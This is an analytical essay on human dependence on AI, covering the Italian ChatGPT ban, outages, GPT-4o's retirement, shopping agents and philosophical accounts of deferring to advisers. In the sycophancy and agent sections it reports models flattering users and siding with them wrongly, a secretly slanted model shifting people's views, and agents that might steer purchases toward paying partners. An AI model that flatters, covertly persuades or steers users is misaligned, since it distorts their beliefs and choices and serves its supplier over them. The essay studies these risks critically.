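GPS has never failed for a month, so the estimate comes from a model. AI services fail fairly often, and governments can block them too. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April until the end of the month.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian software developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. They compared more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The 50% refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. About 2.4% of the developers put one out on an average day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of activity showed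 no significant change. Releases recovered from the third working day, and a developer can easily put off a release for two days.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which looked at whether each developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over a longer period and measured how much work each developer did.

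| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days on each side of the start | Eight weeks before, the four weeks of the ban, four weeks after |
| Change for all developers | Not significant | Down 6.4% during the ban |
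| Who counts as a beginner | Accounts opened in 2017 or later, about half | The newest quarter of accounts |
| Change for beginners | About 8% more likely to do some work | Down 15.2% during the ban |

The two studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code or distracting them. The gain they found for beginners peaked two days into the ban and then shrank, so beginners might have done better in the first week but worse over the month. But Bonabi and colleagues also found a drop in overall output in the first week alone, so the length of the study doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The measures differ too. A developer who does something small every day scores well on Kreitmeir and Raschky's measure but may score badly on Bonabi and colleagues' measure.

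A loss of 6.4% is modest, and the average developer was back to normal in the four weeks after the ban. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so developers had had little time to lose skill, and most of the drop probably came from losing its help. The beginners had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, which is odd if its absence was the only cause. Some may have abandoned their projects, or something else may have changed among new Italian users that spring. A similar ban now would remove much more capable tools from people who have used them for years, so the loss could be far larger.

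During the ban, developers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, though the evidence is borderline. This suggests that ChatGPT had been helping people try unfamiliar things, which is a point in its favour. But the researchers counted the languages people used, and a person can use a language with ChatGPT's help without knowing it well.

Quick recovery would count against deep dependence if people had recovered by working without the tool, but many Italians got round the ban instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide a user's location. Developers could also turn to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't cover. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and found that output fell 5.2% in projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects in other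 languages. They regard the two figures as similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but it is in the direction one would expect if some people had switched to Copilot. Anyone who used a VPN or Copilot still had AI, so the 6.4% drop probably understates how much output would fall without any AI.

The weekly figures show no steady adjustment either. Compared with the week before the ban, and allowing for changes in the other countries, output was down 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Only the first week's drop is clearly different from zero. Developers may have coped well in the second and third weeks, or the figures may just be noisy.

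Investors took the ban more seriously than programmers did. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology fell about 9% relative to less exposed firms. A month without a chatbot could hardly reduce a company's value that much, so investors presumably feared a longer ban or stricter rules. The fall therefore doesn't measure how much work the ban stopped.

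Sudden outages are another test of dependence, because people can't prepare for them or reorganise their work before they end. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, describes Singapore Management University research on eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage and was sharper for companies that had released news that day, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. Professional investors cut back more than private ones. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, found that private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages.

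These results are good evidence that investors were already relying on ChatGPT within months of its release, but they do little to show harm. An investor who can't question a chatbot about a company's results may wait two hours, and some private investors may save money by trading less.

People who go without AI for longer describe more disruption. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to stop using language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some postponed tasks until the study ended, and others accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Participants had underestimated how long work would take without help. A junior developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug", and a student said she would never have taken part if a coding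 assignment had been due that week.

The four days without AI also had benefits. Several participants said they understood their work better and felt that it was more their own, and two found that asking another person helped more than asking a chatbot. The researchers chose people who scored high on a dependence scale and didn't measure the quality of anyone's work, so the diaries can't show how typical or how large the losses were. Participants managed without AI partly by choosing what to leave undone, which they might not be able to do over a longer period.

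### Outages and withdrawn models since 2025

When ChatGPT failed on 10 June 2025, users could turn to rival services. International Business Times UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reported half a million searches for "ChatGPT Down" in America and growing interest in those rivals, but did not measure how many people switched.

Switching to another supplier was harder on the morning of 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down, as Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Individual outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail together. As eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* pointed out, a firm with a backup supplier gains little when both fail. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, also went down. According to International Business Times Australia's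 *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, OpenAI blamed a routing error and fixed it within about an hour, SpaceX blamed its Memphis computing centre for Grok's failure, and all three services were back the same day. No company explained why they had failed together, and it may have been a coincidence.

The 340,000 reports count complaints, not lost work. *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* (Zahn, 2026) puts total downtime over 90 days at 8 hours for ChatGPT and 13 hours for Claude, or about 0.4% and 0.6% of the time. If the claims assessor in the earlier example lost the tool 0.6% of the time, their average score would fall only from 90 to 89.8. Downtime on this scale is a weak reason to avoid AI for ordinary work.

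A supplier can also remove one model for good while the service keeps running. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. After protests it brought GPT-4o back, and OpenAI (2026) later explained to users that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the old model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Small (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o daily, but more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and one woman told the BBC that she had been left in tears over the "death" of her AI husband.

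If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, it still amounts to some 800,000 people. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed 1,482 posts by 381 accounts that protested against the first withdrawal. Lai concluded that users grieved for the model much as people grieve for a friend who has died. The study covered only people upset enough to post, so it is weak evidence of how other users felt.

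Many protesters said that newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), researchers scored 2,100 replies to emotionally difficult conversations and found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models. Neither was the full GPT-5 that had replaced GPT-4o, and the scoring may miss what a person values in a familiar voice. Whatever they had lost, users could not keep using GPT-4o as they could an old calculator, and no other company offered it.

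### Do suppliers make people more reliant?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, is the best-studied way a supplier's choices could increase reliance. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave eleven models Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where commenters had decided that the writer was at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

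Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI's verdict that they were either right or wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving AI over eight rounds. In both, people who got the approving AI said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. Among people who discussed their own conflicts, those who got the approving AI were also 25% more sure they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. People were about as likely to call the approving AI objective as the disapproving one.

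The comparison is less fair than it sounds, because in the live conversations the researchers told the other AI to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. It is not surprising that people preferred flattery to condemnation. An AI that listened, explained the other person's side and left the judgment to the user might have drawn people back just as well. The 13% also measures what people said right after one conversation about coming back, not whether they did.

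*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of AI by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading them. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*: a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, leave their moral judgments to the AI, or hand over decisions that ought to express their own values. It counts losing a skill as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so losing the ability to navigate by the stars would not count.

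| What Sharma and colleagues counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential in moral judgments, or in actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that the person had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the person had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
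| Moderate or severe potential, health or society | About 5% each |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | Below 1% |

In some conversations, people asked what to say to a romantic partner, received a complete script with emojis and instructions on how long to wait, and seemed to send it word for word. Some later told the chatbot they regretted it. The severe rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The measured rates of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. But the classifier is also rough. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could rate a conversation as moderate when a person would call it mild.

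People gave potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would like better. Developers use such programs to reward AI models during training. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Among rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, and the researchers don't claim to know the cause.

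Researchers have measured models' approval of users, and companies commonly train models on human ratings. The link from there to business incentives is an inference. Users like approval, so training on what they like would make models more flattering, people would rely on them more and the companies would earn more. The researchers did not follow users for long enough to see whether flattery made them more dependent, and Sharma and colleagues could look only at single conversations. Neither study shows that a company set out to make people dependent. More use also does not always mean more profit, because a user on a flat subscription who chats all day costs the supplier more to serve.

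GPT-4o doesn't fit easily with the idea that a company's incentives lead it to encourage reliance. Critics called the model dangerously sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it despite protests from the people most attached to it. Small points out that OpenAI also faced wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned the model, so the company had reasons other than its users' welfare. But lawsuits and bad publicity are also incentives, and in this case they discouraged the company from encouraging reliance.

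### Agents that buy and send

Personal agents could give suppliers more influence than chatbots do. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta launched a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up within a month and a half.

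These numbers measure use, not dependence. The claim that agents will steer people's choices is still an inference. Someone who asks a chatbot for a good kettle still sees the shop before paying. An agent could buy one from a shop that pays the company running the agent, and the user might never learn what else was on offer. Search engines already sell the most visible places on the page, but the person searching still has to click. A purchase leaves a receipt, and a shopper can usually return a kettle. An email sent by an agent is harder to take back, and its recipient may never learn that the user hadn't read it.

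Researchers could measure steering fairly directly by giving several agents the same shopping list and budget, then checking whether each agent's purchases favour its supplier's partners. Measuring dependence would take longer, because people would have to use an agent for some months before researchers removed it.

### Competition, portability and models at home

Competition protects users best against high prices and poor service. If one assistant becomes expensive, people can switch to another, as long as it does the same work and doesn't fail at the same time. Competition does less about flattery and might make it worse, since people who prefer approval can switch to an assistant that gives it. Independent tests for flattery would help, because buyers can't easily detect it.

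Portability, the ability to take one's history, saved instructions and connected accounts to another supplier, would make it easier to switch. It would matter most for agents, which are more useful the more information they have about a person and so are harder to replace. It would not have helped the people who missed GPT-4o, since they wanted the model itself. OpenAI at first kept the model available to programmers through its paid interface, so for some users the loss was partly a loss of convenience.

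Running a model on one's own machine would restore most of the control people had with the calculator. Nobody else could raise its price, change how it responds overnight or withdraw it, and it would keep working in any outage except a power cut. Cheng and colleagues ran two smaller models on a machine with a single graphics processor. Unlike a calculator, a downloaded model goes out of date, and its maker chose how it responds before the owner downloaded it.

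Anyone can download seven of the eleven models in the Reddit test. The eleven took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average, so even if the other four always did, these seven must have averaged at least 23%. An owner can instruct a model to be more critical, but only an owner who wants criticism will do so. Owning the model doesn't protect a skill either. The chess players who kept asking for the best move would probably have asked just as often if the program had run on their own computers.

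## Is depending on a decision-maker different in kind from depending on a tool?

Someone who runs a model on a home computer can prevent anyone else from changing it and still let it decide for them. Some philosophers would say the model has become part of the user's own mind. Others would say it has taken the place of a doctor or priest, or that it has become the user's master.

Suppose a man has to decide whether his mother should move into a care home. She is 84, lives alone, has fallen twice this winter and wants to stay where she is. He gives an AI assistant her medical letters, her savings and his own working hours, and asks what he should do. The assistant recommends the move, with clear reasons, and he arranges it the same week. His question is partly factual, such as how likely she is to fall again, and partly about values, such as how much safety is worth to a woman who would rather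 be at home.

### Is the assistant part of his mind?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Someone could build a reassuring argument about AI on this:

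1. If something outside the head does a job that we would call remembering or thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's mind.
2. An AI assistant does such a job for someone who uses it all the time.
3. So the assistant is part of that person's mind, and relying on it is no more worrying than relying on one's own memory.

The first premise is Clark and Chalmers's own, and it explains why a large drop in a withdrawal test need not be a bad sign. They point out that taking away the outside part of such a system lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. They answer the objection that Otto could lose his notebook by noting that Inga loses the use of her memory when she is asleep or drunk, and nobody concludes that her beliefs have vanished. By that standard, an assistant that is down less than 1% of the time is available enough.

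The second premise is the problem. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it earlier.

The assistant could easily be always at hand and regularly consulted, and people often accept AI answers automatically, as the experiments with deliberately wrong chatbots showed. The less the son questions the assistant, the better it qualifies as part of his mind, although the same habit is overreliance whenever the assistant is wrong. Otto's automatic trust is reasonable because he checked each entry when he wrote it down. The son never checked the recommendation to move his mother, but he did check the list of her medicines that he typed in last month. The assistant may therefore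 work like Otto's notebook for the medicines but not for the decision.

Clark and Chalmers doubt that a belief strictly requires earlier acceptance, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Dropping that requirement doesn't help much here. The address was in Otto's notebook before he looked, but the assistant had no stored verdict on the son's mother, and a differently worded question might have produced a different one. The son therefore acquired a new belief when he read the answer, as he would have if a neighbour had told him the same thing.

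Clark and Chalmers's claim about thinking fits the assistant better than their claim about belief. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape fits, so Clark and Chalmers count pressing it as part of thinking. A son who spends an evening putting objections to the assistant and revising his view could be thinking with it in the same way. But the Tetris player still judges whether the shape fits. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) applies the theory to students and concludes that generative AI is likely to substitute for some of their thinking. The son who asks once and books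 the care home is in the same position as those students.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model can itself be an extended system. They connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, which it could search before answering questions about his philosophy. They concluded that the result did not qualify, which suggests that steady access to an outside store isn't enough. Their study was about the machine, so it doesn't answer the son's question about himself. Clark told New Scientist that extending the human mind is neither good nor bad in itself, though he worries about outages.

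Even if the assistant did count as part of the son's mind, that wouldn't show that depending on it is safe. Clark and Chalmers allow that a partner, a secretary or an accountant can hold part of someone's mind, and such an accountant could still steal the person's money. They add that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On that view, counting the assistant as part of the son's mind would make it worse for a company to change it overnight.

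*Generative midtended cognition* (2024), by contrast, argues that generative AI, unlike earlier aids, helps form a person's intentions as well as carry them out. The son may not have thought of a care home until the assistant suggested it. This makes the assistant different from a notebook, but a sister or a family doctor could also have suggested it.

### Letting an adviser judge

Immanuel Kant complained about people who let others do their judging in *An Answer to the Question*, his 1784 essay on what enlightenment is. His examples are a book that serves as one's understanding, a pastor who serves as one's conscience and a doctor who decides what one eats. Someone who can pay for all this, he writes, need not think. His argument goes roughly like this:

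1. Most adults are able to use their own understanding.
2. Many let others judge for them because they are lazy or afraid, and after long enough they can't do anything else.
3. So their immaturity is their own fault, and they should find the courage to think for themselves.

The second premise already includes deskilling and never-skilling. Kant says such people really are incapable of using their understanding, because nobody has ever let them try. He compares them to infants in a walking frame, who would learn to walk if anyone let them fall a few times.

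But Kant blames people only for lacking resolve, not for lacking knowledge. The son can ask what a bone scan means without being immature in Kant's sense, but he is immature if he could weigh his mother's wishes against her safety himself and asks the assistant to decide because he can't face feeling guilty. He would be just as immature if he got his doctor to decide for him. AI makes the decision easier to avoid, because he would have to make an appointment with the doctor and might feel embarrassed, whereas the assistant is free or cheap and answers at midnight.

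Kant also argues that one generation may not bind the next to a state in which it can't correct its mistakes. He was objecting to churches that swore their members to a permanently fixed creed. A society that drifts into relying on AI makes no such agreement, so the argument doesn't strictly apply, but his concern about correcting mistakes does if the next generation finds that hardly anyone can still do the work well enough to notice what is wrong.

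Two centuries later, Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, attacked the ideal of thinking for oneself:

1. An expert has studied a question for longer, and with better training, than a layperson could.
2. The layperson has good reason to believe this.
3. So the rational layperson accepts the expert's view instead of working out an answer alone.

Hardwig calls Kant's ideal romantic. People who followed it in everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because each of us believes far more than we could check. This is true even of experts, and Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50, and one group spent about 60 analysing roughly a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took around 280 person-years, or several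 working lifetimes. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

This is a strong defence of asking for advice, and it covers the factual half of the son's question, since a geriatrician knows far more than he does about the risk of another fall. But Hardwig limits his argument to matters on which there can be evidence, and it is not obvious that this includes how much a mother's wish to stay at home should count. Zagzebski (2014) goes further in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, arguing that people can be justified in believing on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, even if they accept that autonomy matters. That comes closer to the case of Kant's pastor, but the son would still need some reason to think the assistant is a good judge of what he owes his mother.

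Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. When a doctor tells the son that falls tend to recur, the doctor may be relying on a colleague, who relies on researchers who followed patients for years. An assistant learned from such research but also from a great deal of other text, and the son can't tell which produced its answer. If the assistant cites a study and he or his doctor looks it up, that restores the chain. A good track record could substitute for the chain, as it does with calculators, but nobody can compile one for care decisions because nobody sees how the mother would have fared at home.

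### Which safeguards carry over?

People who trust experts can protect themselves to some extent. Hardwig thinks a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the answer, lies, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. Most people also count on the expert having something to lose.

Advice from an AI assistant comes with less accountability than advice from a doctor. A doctor who recommends the move has to defend the recommendation if the move goes badly, and can lose the right to practise. The assistant faces no such consequences. Its supplier can be sued, as OpenAI was over GPT-4o, but no one at the company knew about the son's question, and he would find it hard to prove that the advice caused any particular harm.

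Accountability can also work against human judgment when a person who disagrees with a machine takes the risk alone. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether patients asking for opioid painkillers are addicted. Its predictions may count painkillers bought for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences.

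Rival experts are easier to find than ever, since the son can put the same question to three assistants in a few minutes. What he learns depends on whether they make the same mistakes. As an invented example, suppose two advisers each get a yes-or-no question wrong one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated and they agree, the chance that both are wrong is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.81} \approx 1.2\%.$$

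If the second adviser repeats half of the first one's mistakes, it is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.85} \approx 5.6\%.$$

Agreement still helps in the second case, but much less. Assistants from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their mistakes are probably related. Doctors from the same medical school have a milder version of this problem. Asking one doctor and one assistant separately may well be better than asking two assistants.

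Shared stakes carry over least well from human advisers to AI. If the son's sister tells him to move their mother into a care home, she will visit the same home and perhaps pay half the fees. An AI company has a stake in whether he keeps using its assistant, which is different from a stake in his mother's welfare. Hardwig notes that an expert's bias matters more to laypeople than to colleagues, because colleagues can test the expert's arguments. Specialists could do this for the son by testing assistants on questions about elderly care.

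An AI assistant also has some advantages over human advisers. A patient can ask it for the best case against its own recommendation, then ask again, without taking up a doctor's afternoon or offending anyone. Overall, dependence on AI as an adviser repeats an old pattern with weaker safeguards, several of which people could rebuild.

### A thing, a person or its owner's instrument?

Hardwig was concerned with whether advice is reliable. Jean-Jacques Rousseau was concerned with what dependence does to freedom. In *Emile, or Education*, his 1762 book on bringing up an imaginary boy, he separates dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. His distinction seems to favour AI:

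1. Dependence on things does no harm to liberty, while dependence on people corrupts both master and servant.
2. An AI assistant is a thing.
3. So depending on it does no harm to liberty.

The conclusion depends on what Rousseau means by a thing. He thinks people patiently accept the nature of things but resent another person's ill will. A child accepts that there are no cakes left unless he suspects a lie. Rousseau's remedy for dependence on people is law, and he says that if laws were as unbreakable as the laws of nature, dependence on people would become dependence on things. A thing in this sense is impersonal and impossible to bend. An assistant that flatters its user, changes its advice when he pushes back and behaves differently after an update is a machine, but it is not a thing in this sense. A published points system for allocating care home places comes much closer.

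Rousseau's own teaching method also shows how dependence on a person can look like dependence on things. The tutor in *Emile* must never let the boy think that anyone claims authority over him. He prevents what he doesn't want without giving a reason, so the boy takes the obstacles he meets for necessity and doesn't see that he depends on the man who arranged them. An assistant's defaults, the options it lists first and the ones it leaves out can look just as neutral. Rousseau also warns in the book that anyone who has to see with another's eyes must will what that other wills. He was writing about kings and their ministers, but the warning fits a son who knows his mother's situation mainly from the assistant's summary of her medical letters.

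Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic and not from any modern party, have worked this worry into a theory of freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to the Latin word for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's earlier definition, according to which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices, at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could. Applied to AI, the argument is this:

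1. Being subject to power that someone can use at will and with impunity is a wrong, even if they use it kindly.
2. People who depend on an AI assistant are subject to such power.
3. So depending on the assistant wrongs them, however good its advice.

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think an unused power takes nothing away, and that what matters is how likely someone is to use it. The example of the kind master is a good reply, because his slave will still spend his life guessing what the master wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that dominated people typically have cause for resentment. That seems true of the slave but less obviously true of someone who uses a chatbot.

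The second premise depends on who has the power, and one candidate is the AI itself. *Friendly AI will still be our master* argues that even if a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, were kind to us, we would be like pets with good owners, because it could interfere in our choices without regard to our interests. The argument needs an AI with real power over people. The son's assistant can only advise, and he can close the window. If he lets an agent sign the contract with the care home, the agent has a little power, which he can take back. An AI that decided how many hours of home help each elderly person received, with nobody able to overrule it, would have a great deal of power.

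Hamilton describes an opposing argument by Sparks and Jayaram (2022), who say that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. Algorithms, they add, also remove discretion and the effects of mood, hunger and pride from human decisions. The mother might well prefer a published rule to an official who dislikes her. But Sparks and Jayaram set the condition that the algorithm must not simply pass on the will of its makers. If it does, its makers dominate her through it.

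That leaves the company that owns the assistant as the most likely master. It could tilt the assistant's recommendations towards care homes that pay it. According to Pettit, as Hamilton quotes him, freedom requires that no doorkeeper be able to close a door, jam it or conceal it more or less without cost. The danger for the son is concealment. If the assistant never mentions that a nurse could visit his mother every morning, he loses that option even though no one has forbidden it. An accidental omission isn't domination, because Pettit counts only more or less intentional interference. A restriction that the person wants, such as a locked drinks cupboard for an alcoholic, isn't domination either. The test is whether the company could leave the nurse out on purpose and get away with it.

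How much power the company could have over the son depends on courts, regulators, rival assistants and how easily he could manage without its assistant. If he could still call a doctor and make up his own mind, the company has little power over him. If he couldn't, its power grows with his dependence, so asking how he would cope without the assistant gives a rough measure of that power. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that seem innocent, and in those cases people can't simply stop using them.

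Domination through a technology isn't new. If regulators let it, a power company could force its terms on a town by threatening to cut off supply. Electricity is a better comparison than the calculator for this danger, because a calculator's maker has no such power over a pupil. Hamilton's remedy, giving people ways to hold the owners of algorithms to account, is roughly what governments did with electricity. An AI assistant's owner can also influence what a person thinks the options are. Newspaper owners and search engines can already do this, but an assistant does it in private and about that person's own situation, which is probably only a difference of degree.

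### Giving up control in one place to gain it in another

Even with an honest supplier and a reliable assistant, the son might lose something by not making the decision. Buijsman and colleagues think autonomy requires both competence and authentic values, meaning values that don't come from a distorting influence. Because they consider autonomy in single areas of life as well as in a life as a whole, they can say when a loss doesn't matter. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be better off if they and the AI together produce better code than before. Buijsman and colleagues think much dependence on technology is like this, with people giving up control over one task to get more control over their larger goals.

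They think decisions and values are different, and one can set out their reasoning as an argument:

1. Giving up control over a task is worth it when it helps a person reach goals that they have set and can judge.
2. Someone who hands over decisions about goals and values also hands over the setting and judging.
3. So the exchange that justifies calculators and coding assistants doesn't justify handing over such decisions.

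The son's case shows where the difference lies. If the assistant compares the fees of nine care homes, finds a hidden charge in a contract and works out which benefits his mother can claim, he loses some practice at paperwork but has several more evenings to spend with her. This helps him do right by her, as he understands it. If the assistant also decides what doing right by her means, he can't use his own standard to judge whether relying on it was worthwhile.

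The first premise seems sound, but the second is too strong. Asking for a recommendation doesn't erase a person's values, and the son could reject an answer that struck him as heartless. The argument works only if people's values shift towards the AI's without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues cite two studies that point this way. In Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a model secretly set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, as did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it didn't. In Vicente and Matute (2023), people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more of the same kind of error when they later worked without it.

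These are short studies, and the second tested people on only one task after the help ended. Buijsman and colleagues present the lasting drift of values as a hypothesis. Their standard is also demanding. They say a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, but people absorb values from parents, friends and newspapers without noticing, and few of us would call all of those values inauthentic. A defender could stress "in principle", since a friend can always point out the change, but a friend can also point out a change caused by an AI.

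The stronger reason for concern is that one model advises a great many families. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT tended to align with American norms and opinions. Some families think an adult child who moves a parent into care has failed them, while others consider the move ordinary and loving. An assistant that treats one of these views as the sensible default could slowly spread it to people who started with the other. Missionaries and television have also spread norms this way, so this concern supports the amplification view better than the difference-in-kind view.

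Buijsman and colleagues also point out that users get few signs that an AI is failing. People can see when a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has spoiled a scan by breathing. Without such signs, people don't know when to stop trusting the tool and start thinking. On the son's factual questions, a warning that his mother's case is unlike those the model learned from would help, but on the question of values there may never be a sign that the AI is failing.

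Their remedies mostly change the AI's role. Consultants who let a language model write the first draft of a report did 23% worse at solving the problem than consultants who wrote it themselves. In a breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and one AI read the scans independently, and patients were sent for further tests if either flagged a concern. This caught more cancers and saved time, and the radiologist kept practising. The son could do something similar by writing down his view and his reasons before he asks the assistant.

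### Moral deskilling

A person may also become worse at moral decisions by making fewer of them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls *moral deskilling*. In a 2015 paper, she argued that people acquire moral skills much as they acquire practical ones, through repeated practice, and that technology can take away opportunities for practice or provide better ones. The argument that people who delegate moral decisions to AI will judge worse assumes both that moral judgment needs practice and that AI will remove that practice.

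The first premise is plausible, although the experiments on AI and skill have tested fractions, essays and colonoscopies, and nobody can score a moral judgment in the same way. Most people decide only once or twice in their lives whether to move a parent into care, so no one gets good at it by repetition. The son prepares for that decision through years of smaller things, such as noticing that his mother has stopped cooking, or working out from a phone call that she is frightened and won't admit it. So he would lose more by letting an assistant write his messages to her for ten years than by asking it once about the care home.

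The second premise depends on how he uses the assistant. If it asks what his mother said when he raised the subject, and he realises he never raised it, he gets practice he would otherwise have missed. People who practised writing cover letters with AI examples improved, and something similar might happen here. AI would also not be the first thing to take such practice away. Care homes took over work that used to teach families how to look after elderly relatives, and most families were glad of it. It is hard to say whether people also lost some moral skill, but anyone who expects AI to cause moral deskilling should expect that care homes caused some too.

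### Does someone have to decide?

All these arguments concern the person who delegates. The mother has an interest too, and Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that a correct decision can still wrong the person it is about. Her examples are judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people they decide about, but a son has such duties as well. Put in steps, her argument is:

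1. When someone with a duty to a person makes a decision that will change that person's life, the person is owed someone who understands what is at stake for them and takes responsibility for the decision.
2. An AI can't do this.
3. So to hand over the decision is to fail the person, even if the AI gets it right.

Susienka thinks the person who hands over the decision loses something too, the dignity that comes from taking responsibility. Unlike the arguments about reliability, hers doesn't weaken as AI improves. Even if the assistant could predict falls perfectly, the son would still owe his mother an explanation from someone who had thought about what leaving her house would mean to her.

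Susienka's argument doesn't require people to refuse an AI's recommendations. If those recommendations would spare many old people a fatal fall, refusing them so that their children can feel the weight of the decision seems self-indulgent, and the mother may care more about the right answer than about who bears that weight. The son can take the assistant's advice, check that he agrees with its reasons, tell his mother in his own words and stay while she is angry with him. He then bears the weight of the decision, with the assistant as his adviser. Susienka wants a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and she wants the public to decide which ones.

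Her argument is also weakest when the human decision is a formality. A son who approves the recommendation in ten seconds has technically decided, but his mother gains nothing from that. People avoided such decisions long before AI. Families wait for a doctor to say that their mother can't go home so that none of them has to say it, but the doctor can at least sit down with her.

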